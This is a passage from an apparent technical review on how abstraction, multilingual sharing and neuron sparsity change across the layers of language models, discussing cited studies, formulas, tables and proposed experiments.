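A series of forum experiments tested relations in decoders directly, using very short texts and simple classifiers. In Llama-3.2-3B, a 28-layer model from 2024, properties of a single object, such as whether an apple is edible, were easiest to read in layers 2–7. Relations between two items, such as whether an animal would eat a given food, were clearest in layers 8–12, and analogies between two pairs of items in layers 10–15. This order is consistent with abstraction increasing with depth, as in BERT, but the increase ends about halfway through the model.

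In the 80-layer Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, relations and analogies peaked twice, in layers 12–16 and again in layers 25–33. Qwen-2.5-72B showed the same pattern, but DeepSeek-V2.5, a mixture-of-experts model, did not. It is unclear what the second peak means. It was most visible in the outputs of attention layers, and at about the same depth the model was best at retaining information from before a filler passage of roughly 100 words. The later layers might therefore be retrieving earlier content to combine it with the wider context rather than making it more abstract. The analogy test used only 50 analogies, but the double peak also appeared in the other relation experiments.

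### What feed-forward layers add

Most of these results are about the residual stream, which still contains much of what earlier layers added. A classifier that finds a topic at layer 20 may be detecting something a neuron added at layer 5. Learning what the feed-forward layers contribute requires looking at their own outputs.

Feed-forward layers can begin contributing to abstraction very early. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) studied how the 2023 model Llama2-7B turns word fragments into words. They traced most of this process to layer 1, where attention carries a signal from the earlier fragments to the last one, and the feed-forward layer combines that signal with the last fragment's own vector. This is a step towards abstraction, from spelling to words, although the result still represents a particular word.

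Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, examined the next steps. They trained 12-layer models on five languages and then trained transcoders to reproduce the feed-forward outputs. For each transcoder feature, they computed the share p of its active text sequences that came from each language, and scored the feature by

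H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p₅ log p₅) / log 5

A feature active only in French scores 0, one equally active in all five languages scores 1, and one equally active in two scores 0.43. Average scores were low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again near the output, whether English made up 20% or 90% of the training text. In a model trained without English, they peaked in layers 5–6. The pattern also appeared in Llama 3.2 1B, where Martins and Dunn could identify the language at every depth, but not in 4-layer models.

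Tezuka and Inoue looked for individual neurons that carry the content into the shared space and out of it. Let h be the stream just before a feed-forward layer, c the centre of the target region, and aᵢvᵢ the write of neuron i. They scored each neuron by the average of

similarity(h + aᵢvᵢ, c) − similarity(h, c)

In layers 1–20, the target was the centre of English and the other language combined, and in layers 21–32 it was the centre of the other language alone. Neurons that move the stream back towards a particular language were mostly in the final layer. The researchers then switched off the 1,000 neurons (about 0.2% of the total) that did most to move the stream into the shared space. This sharply reduced how much more similar translations were to each other than unrelated sentences were. Switching off 1,000 random neurons from the same layers had almost no effect. However, the selected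 neurons probably make much larger changes to the stream than random ones, so some of the damage may not be specific to meaning.

Late layers then promote particular tokens. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) trained 12-layer models and measured the angle between the vocabulary projection of each write and the model's final scores, where 0° means the write points straight at the prediction and 90° means it is unrelated. In the five of nine training runs that produced usable models, feed-forward writes averaged 84.5° in layers 1–7 and fell to about 55° over the last four layers. The final prediction became the top token and stayed there at layer 9.2 on average, though for 39% of positions this happened only in the last layer. The last few feed-forward layers supplied almost all of the winning token's score.

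The late layers mostly add the answer to the residual stream rather than convert earlier content into it. Oskin found that the best rotation of the earlier vectors explained only 38% of the change over the last layers. Abstract content from the middle layers can therefore remain in the stream while the late feed-forward layers add specific tokens. This would explain why *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* found features for dialogue and style in a model's last layer.

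An angle near 90° shows that a write does not yet favour the answer, but it does not show that the write represents a concept. Models may not need such angles. Oskin trained other models with a penalty that made every layer point towards the final prediction. The six usable models had an average perplexity of 19.5, compared with 19.2 without the penalty. However, their feed-forward and attention writes were huge and nearly cancelled each other out.

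### When depth should make content more abstract

Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, offer a mathematical theory of when abstraction rises with depth. They define abstraction differently, by how consistent a concept's direction is across contexts. For gender, the abstraction score α could be the cosine similarity between the vector from "queen" to "king" and the vector from "woman" to "man". If α is 1, a classifier that has learned to tell kings from queens can also tell men from women.

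The theory describes deep linear networks, which have no activation functions, so each layer simply multiplies its input by a matrix. It covers two concepts with two values each, such as gender and royalty, and assumes that training strengthens every layer equally. Combining the paper's two formulas for depth gives the score of layer ℓ at the end of training, in a network with L hidden layers:

arctanh α_ℓ = (1 − ℓ/(L+1)) × arctanh α_input + (ℓ/(L+1)) × arctanh α_target

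Here arctanh stretches the scale near 1 and −1. On the stretched scale, abstraction changes by the same amount at each step from the inputs, through the layers, to the targets, the outputs the network learns to produce. If the inputs score 0.2 and the targets 0.8, three hidden layers score 0.40, 0.57 and 0.70. If the input and target scores are swapped, the layers' scores fall from 0.70 to 0.40. Abstraction therefore rises with depth only if the targets are more abstract than the inputs, and it cannot peak at a middle layer.

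Results from small image networks matched the theory even though these networks have activation functions, and α rose from layer to layer. For language, Yang and colleagues tested only the end of the residual stream in Gemma 4 E2B, a 2026 model, using 18 concepts such as English versus Spanish. The theory predicts that activation functions weaken concept alignment. When the researchers removed the GELU from the last feed-forward layer, α rose for all 18 concepts, and classifiers transferred about one percentage point better on average. The activation function in that layer makes these concepts slightly less abstract in this sense.

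Abstraction rises with depth only if the targets score higher than the inputs, and next-token prediction may not meet this condition. Labels such as "square" or "circle" are perfectly abstract, but Yang and colleagues point out that next tokens are noisy because they are sampled from a distribution. They add that the inputs can compensate if they represent the concepts clearly enough. However, this compensation applies to a different condition, that the input and target scores sum to more than zero. Clearer inputs make it harder for the targets to score higher than the inputs.

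The answer probably depends on the concept. Suppose every token, as input or target, has its own vector, orthogonal to all the others. The differences "king" minus "queen" and "man" minus "woman" are then orthogonal too, so α_input is 0. But "The king said that" and "The man said that" are both likely to continue with "he", while the same sentences about the queen and the woman are likely to continue with "she". The two differences between targets therefore point in the same direction, so α_target is high and the theory predicts a rise.

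If "dog" leads to "barks", "cat" to "meows", "perro" to "ladra" and "gato" to "maúlla", all four targets are different tokens. Both α_input and α_target are 0, so the theory predicts that English and Spanish share no direction for the difference between dogs and cats in any layer. Real models nevertheless represent translations similarly in their middle layers. Something that the theory leaves out must cause this, perhaps that a model needs fewer neurons if it uses the same ones for several languages.

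## Whether sparsity is a sign of abstraction

The share of active neurons and the kind of content in a layer both change with depth, so one might indicate the other. Researchers have proposed four links between them, but disagree about whether abstract content should come with few or many active neurons. The variation in sparsity across layers could also result mostly from how training works and reveal little about content.

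### Four proposed links

Geva and colleagues observe that in their 16-layer model from 2019, the number of active neurons drops towards layer 10, where semantic patterns also become more common than shallow ones. They call the match interesting but do not test it or propose a mechanism. The match alone does not show that few active neurons are a sign of semantic content. If they were, the number of active neurons should also stay low in layers 11–16, where semantic patterns still dominate.

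Voita and colleagues propose nearly the opposite for OPT, a 2022 model family whose early layers are sparse. They attribute this to the ratio of concepts to neurons. Early layers mostly encode shallow patterns such as single words, which are few enough that many can have their own neuron. Later layers cannot dedicate neurons this way because fine-grained meanings greatly outnumber neurons. A larger model has more neurons to dedicate, which would explain why the larger OPT models are sparser. They allow for exceptions, such as BERT's knowledge neurons.

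Having more concepts than neurons makes a layer dense only if enough of the concepts are present at once, and Voita and colleagues did not measure how many are. Suppose a layer has 1,000 neurons and dedicates one neuron to each of 500 words, and each word makes up 0.1% of the text. The layer uses half its neurons, each of these fires on 0.1% of tokens, and the active fraction of the layer is 0.05%. Now suppose the layer has to represent 10,000 meanings, each present on 0.1% of tokens and spread over five neurons. About ten meanings are present at a time, so about 50 neurons are active. The layer uses all its neurons, and both the firing rate and the active fraction are about 5%. But if each meaning were present on only 0.001% of tokens, the active fraction would be 0.05% again.

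It is also doubtful that early layers run out of shallow patterns. In some early layers of the 66-billion-parameter model, about 25,000 neurons or more are dead, yet no layer has detectors for more than about 1,500 tokens. The dead neurons could have detected thousands more tokens, or pairs of tokens. Voita and colleagues think these neurons may instead respond to very rare patterns, which would also fit their account. But because the account fits whether the neurons are unused or respond to rare patterns, neither result would support it much.

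Wild and Anderson describe two extremes. In a "continuous shared subspace", every neuron has an informative nonzero activation on every token, and the information lies in the sizes of the activations. In a "binary representation", each neuron is either on or off, and the information lies in which ones are on. A binary representation needs more neurons, because it takes four on-off neurons to represent as many values as one neuron with 16 distinguishable levels. Wild and Anderson suggest that their six-layer decoder moves from the first extreme towards the second, because its first layer uses a small set of neurons often and its last two layers use a large set rarely.

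Their measurements record only whether an activation is nonzero. If the later neurons are close to on-off switches, their nonzero activations should also cluster around one level, which these measurements cannot show. The proposal also covers only how a layer encodes features, not what the features are. A neuron that detects the word "school" can be as much of a switch as one that detects car sales in any wording.

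Cetin and colleagues associate abstract processing with many active neurons. In their recommended 28-layer model, activity peaks in the early-middle layers, and they note that previous studies located much of a model's reasoning and knowledge retrieval at these depths. They did not check where reasoning or retrieval happens in their own models.

### Profiles that form without meaning

Layers differ in sparsity even when there is no abstract content to represent, as with random data or an untrained network. Li and colleagues trained vision transformers on random images and labels, and the layers still developed unequal sparsity. Wild and Anderson found that later layers of the decoder they studied used fewer neurons than earlier ones in the first training batch. Because the initial weights of all layers are drawn in the same way, they infer that random layers change their inputs in a way that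 leaves more neurons inactive in later layers.

Training then switched on 0.05% of the first layer's neurons and 12.2% of the last layer's, and the share rose with each layer in between. Wild and Anderson offer two explanations. Later layers may learn features that benefit from more neurons. Or, regardless of what the features mean, neurons in later layers may switch on more easily because the layers below them keep changing their inputs.

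The results show that a profile can arise without meaningful content, but they don't rule out that content shapes the profiles of language models. The order of the layers in the first batch reversed during training, so the starting profile does not predict the final one. Random data also changed the profile of the vision transformers, so real data must have some influence on it.

### What each account predicts

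The table lists each proposal's predictions for the three measures of activity. The first row states the remark by Geva and colleagues as a general rule, which is a stronger claim than they make.

| Proposal | Active fraction | Used fraction | Firing rate | Profiles that fit | Profiles that do not fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few active neurons mark semantic content | Lowest where content is most semantic | No prediction | No prediction | 16-layer model, around layer 10 | OPT |
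| Early layers dedicate neurons to shallow patterns | Rises with depth | Rises with depth | Rises with depth | OPT | Six-layer decoder (firing rate), T5-Base |
| Features shift from shared to on-off | No clear prediction | Rises with depth | Falls with depth | Six-layer decoder | OPT (firing rate), T5-Base (first encoder layer) |
| Many active neurons mark reasoning and retrieval | Peaks in early-middle layers | No prediction | No prediction | 28-layer decoder with no penalty or a mild one, six-layer decoder, roughly Nemotron-H-8B | 28-layer decoder with a strong penalty, T5-Base |
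| Profiles reflect training | Changes with training settings | Changes with training settings | Changes with training settings | Vision transformers on random data, six-layer decoder at different learning rates | None, because it excludes no particular shape |

Each of the four research groups proposed its link after seeing the profile of its own model, so a good fit to that model does not test the link. Other models provide better evidence, but the results are mixed. The used fraction cannot distinguish the account by Voita and colleagues from the one by Wild and Anderson, because it should rise under both. The firing rate could distinguish them, but the results from OPT and the six-layer decoder support different accounts.

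Another problem with the rule in the first row is that its prediction depends on where abstract content is. If abstraction rises steadily with depth, the six-layer decoder fits the rule fairly well, since its last two layers have the lowest active fractions. If abstraction peaks in the middle layers, T5-Base fits the rule but the six-layer decoder doesn't. Most profiles can therefore be made to agree with the rule by choosing between these two views of abstraction.

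OPT allows a better comparison, because researchers have studied both properties in the same family. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) uses intrinsic dimension, a measure that does not count active neurons, to associate abstraction with the middle layers of models such as OPT-1.3B. An earlier study found that layer 17 of this 24-layer model best predicted brain activity. Dead neurons occur only in the first half of the OPT models, so by these measures the sparsest layers come before the most abstract ones. This counts against treating sparsity as a sign of abstraction, although the evidence comes from only one model family.

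### Why matching curves are weak evidence

A model has few layers, so the layer with the least activity could easily fall near the switch to semantic patterns by chance. If it were equally likely to be any of 16 layers, it would be within one layer of the switch about 19% of the time (3 out of 16). Neighbouring layers also resemble each other because they read from nearly the same residual stream, so 16 layers provide less evidence than 16 independent measurements would.

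Many other things change with depth, including how close a layer is to the output and how much earlier layers have already added to the residual stream. Any two properties that both rise steadily with depth will correlate strongly, even if neither affects the other. Adding more layers would make the correlation more precise but would not show whether one property affects the other.

If the peak of activity marks knowledge retrieval, the mild penalty in Cetin and colleagues' models moved retrieval about seven layers towards the input. But the models with and without this penalty answered school science questions about equally well. The mildly penalised model got 74.3% of an easier set and 37.5% of a harder one right, compared with 72.5% and 36.7% for the unpenalised model. Retrieval may have moved, since each model was trained from scratch, but it is at least as likely that the peak moved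 for reasons unrelated to retrieval.

The step from rare firing to abstract content is weaker still. How often a neuron fires depends on how often its pattern occurs and on how many tokens each occurrence covers:

firing rate = occurrences per token × tokens covered by each occurrence

A neuron that detects a word appearing once in 10,000 tokens fires on 0.01% of tokens. Suppose another neuron tracks a topic that comes up once in 20,000 tokens and stays active for 200 tokens each time. It fires on 1% of tokens, a rate a hundred times higher, although its pattern is more abstract and starts half as often. A neuron for an unusual relation could fire less often than either. OPT's token detectors are real examples of neurons that fire rarely because they respond to particular words.

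Unfamiliar text might also lower activity. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026) associates sparser representations with inputs less like what a model is used to. Difficult abstract prose and a list of chemical codes may both be unfamiliar to a model, so sparse activity may not be a sign of abstraction.

### Which tokens activate the most neurons

Comparing tokens within one model avoids some of these problems. In Cetin and colleagues' model with the mild penalty, predictable fragments such as "doi" activate the fewest neurons, and words such as "Vermont" and "formaldehyde" activate the most. "Loud", "enduring" and "Greeks" also rank near the top. The ranking excludes any type of token that made up less than 1 in 16,384 tokens.

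This ranking does not separate abstract words from concrete ones. "Enduring" is fairly abstract, but "Vermont" names a place and "formaldehyde" a substance. Predictability fits the ranking better, and Cetin and colleagues conclude that the model concentrates its computation on tokens that carry a lot of information or have little earlier context. The first tokens of a text activate the most neurons, although the model has the least context there for working out a topic or a relation. This is evidence against treating many active neurons as a sign of abstract content.

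The ranking fits knowledge retrieval better than abstraction. According to Meng and colleagues, feed-forward layers retrieve facts about a subject when the model processes the end of its name, and "Vermont" and "Greeks" are the kind of words that would trigger this. Retrieving facts about Vermont need not involve abstraction.

The evidence is limited because the published examples are the extremes of a ranking, and the averages combine all layers, which could hide a layer that responds more to abstract words. The penalty may also have helped create the pattern by favoring the use of fewer neurons on easy tokens, so the ranking might be different in a model trained without it.

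### Changing sparsity and looking at content

An experiment can separate sparsity from depth by fixing the same level of sparsity in every layer. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) trained a five-layer model on simple children's stories and kept only the eight largest of the 8,192 activations in each layer. Because about 0.1% of activations are kept at every depth, the active fraction cannot show which layers are more abstract. The neurons still differ between layers. Among 20 neurons chosen at random, one in layer 1 responds to "who" and "whom", one in layer 2 to "listen" in phrases such as "did not listen", and one in layer 4 to the colon or dash just before a surprising object appears.

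This sparsity made neurons easier to describe. In a description test like the one Ye and colleagues used, where random guessing scores 0.5, the sparse model scored 0.866. An ordinary model that predicts text equally well scored 0.605, and an ordinary model of the same width scored 0.667. However, these scores do not measure abstraction. Korznikov and colleagues say that their model's neurons specialise in surface-level grammar, the states of characters and simple storytelling conventions, which they attribute to the model's small size.

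They also trained a replacement for the middle layer, with 1,024 neurons and no limit on how many could be active. It reproduced the original layer's outputs with a normalised error of 0.078. It took about 20 replacement neurons to reproduce most of what each original neuron did, and each replacement neuron mixed about 150 of the original ones. One combined words for body parts, verbs after "they", and expressions of time. The two layers compute nearly the same function, so their contributions to the model must be about equally abstract, even though one uses far fewer neurons at a time. The result also supports part of the account by Voita and colleagues, because reducing the number of neurons did force features to share them. But here the ratio of features to neurons changed while the content stayed the same.

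Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025), in *TopK Language Models*, come closest to changing sparsity in training and measuring content at every depth. They trained 24-layer models that keep only the 64 largest entries of the vector passed on by each layer, except in the last two layers. These entries belong to the residual stream and are not feed-forward neurons. For each entry, the researchers computed the share p of its total activation that came from each token in the vocabulary, and from these its token entropy:

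H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

An entry that responds to a single token scores 0, and one that responds equally to n tokens scores log n. In the ordinary models, the average score was 9.3–9.5 in the first few layers, dropped sharply around layer 6, then rose gradually to 8–9 near the output. In the sparse models, it was 6–7 at nearly every depth. If the logarithms are natural, the sparse models' scores are equivalent to responding equally to about 400–1,100 tokens, compared with 11,000–13,000 for the early layers of the ordinary models. A second score, based on how similar in meaning an entry's preferred tokens are, was also lower in the sparse models.

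Imposing sparsity made the units more selective and reduced the differences between layers. Units tied to fewer tokens are, if anything, less abstract, in the sense that they depend more on wording. One entry responded to "work" in almost every layer.

The entropy formula requires non-negative activations, but ordinary residual streams contain negative entries, so the baseline scores are hard to interpret. The sparse models were also considerably weaker, so some of the change in content may come from their having learned less. In the wider 24-layer model, accuracy on the easier science questions fell from 64.1% to 32.6%, although Takahashi and colleagues describe the drop in accuracy as small.

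Interpretability can also improve while a measure of sparsity worsens. In *Self-Ablating Transformers*, Ferrao, Pepper and colleagues (2025) trained small models to make good predictions both normally and with only a few units switched on in each layer, then removed the restriction after training. The neurons became more specialised, but the L1 norm of the activations (the sum of their absolute values) rose, which Ferrao and colleagues interpret as lower sparsity. Doubling every activation would also double this sum without activating any more neurons, so the rise is weak evidence about the fraction of neurons that are active.

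Measuring sparsity on different vectors can cause similar confusion. *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models* (2024) reports that CRATE, a model designed to be sparse, has denser activations than GPT-2. But the figures for CRATE include the residual stream, while those for GPT-2 cover only the hidden units of its feed-forward layers.

### Tests that would decide between the accounts

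A test within one layer would hold depth constant. Researchers could choose neurons with a wide range of firing rates and ask people who don't know these rates to judge whether each neuron responds to a word, a topic or a relation. They could check the judgements with paraphrases that avoid the original words and distractors that reuse them. They would also have to compare patterns that cover similar shares of the text, so that they do not mistake rare words for rare ideas. If rare firing is a sign of abstraction, the neurons that fire least should pass the paraphrase test most often. If Voita and colleagues are right that many rarely firing neurons in early layers detect single words, the opposite should hold in those layers.

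No published study appears to have done this. Korznikov and colleagues give firing rates for some of their neurons, and four examples show what such data would look like:

| What activates the neuron | Layer | Firing rate |
|---|---|---|
| Words of praise such as "good" and "great" | 1 | 0.12% |
| The lesson at the end of a story | 3 | 0.03% |
| The colon or dash before a surprise | 4 | 0.45% |
| The phrase "made sure" | 5 | 0.01% |

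Of the four neurons, the one that activates least often responds to a fixed phrase, and the one that activates most often responds to a point in the story. These labels are uncertain, though. The strongest published examples for the layer 3 neuron all peak on the word "lesson", so it may be a word detector, much like the "press" neuron. But it also responds to "that" in "learned that", at about a tenth of its maximum activation, which suggests something slightly broader. Four neurons from four layers are too few to settle whether sparsity is a sign of abstraction, but Korznikov and colleagues have released such profiles for the whole model. For a larger model, researchers could start from the descriptions that Choi and colleagues wrote for every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, although its layers are gated, so they would need to choose a cutoff for counting a neuron as active.

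The other test is to change sparsity during training and then measure abstraction. Cetin and colleagues have already done the first part. One could run paraphrase and translation tests on the feed-forward outputs of their 28-layer models to see whether the most abstract layers move when the peak of activity moves from layer 13 to layer 6. If the most abstract layers don't move, the peak is not a sign of abstraction. A clearer experiment would train two models with the same average sparsity, one with sparse early layers and dense late layers, the other with the reverse. If active neurons and abstract content are linked, reversing the sparsity profile should also change where abstract content appears.

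Such comparisons should use models that predict text equally well, since a weaker model may have less abstract content at any level of sparsity. Korznikov and colleagues fitted a formula that helps with this:

loss ≈ 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

K is the number of active neurons per layer, and M is the layer's width as a multiple of the residual stream's. By this formula, reducing K from 64 to 8 requires about 2.3 times as many neurons to keep the loss the same. The extra width could itself affect abstraction, so the experiment also needs wide models with no limit on the number of active neurons.

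Korznikov and colleagues have released 35 models that cover seven widths and five settings for K, including no limit, but have not rated how abstract the neurons are. All 35 share one random seed and one order of training texts. This makes them easier to compare, but researchers would have to train more copies to find out how much abstraction varies by chance.
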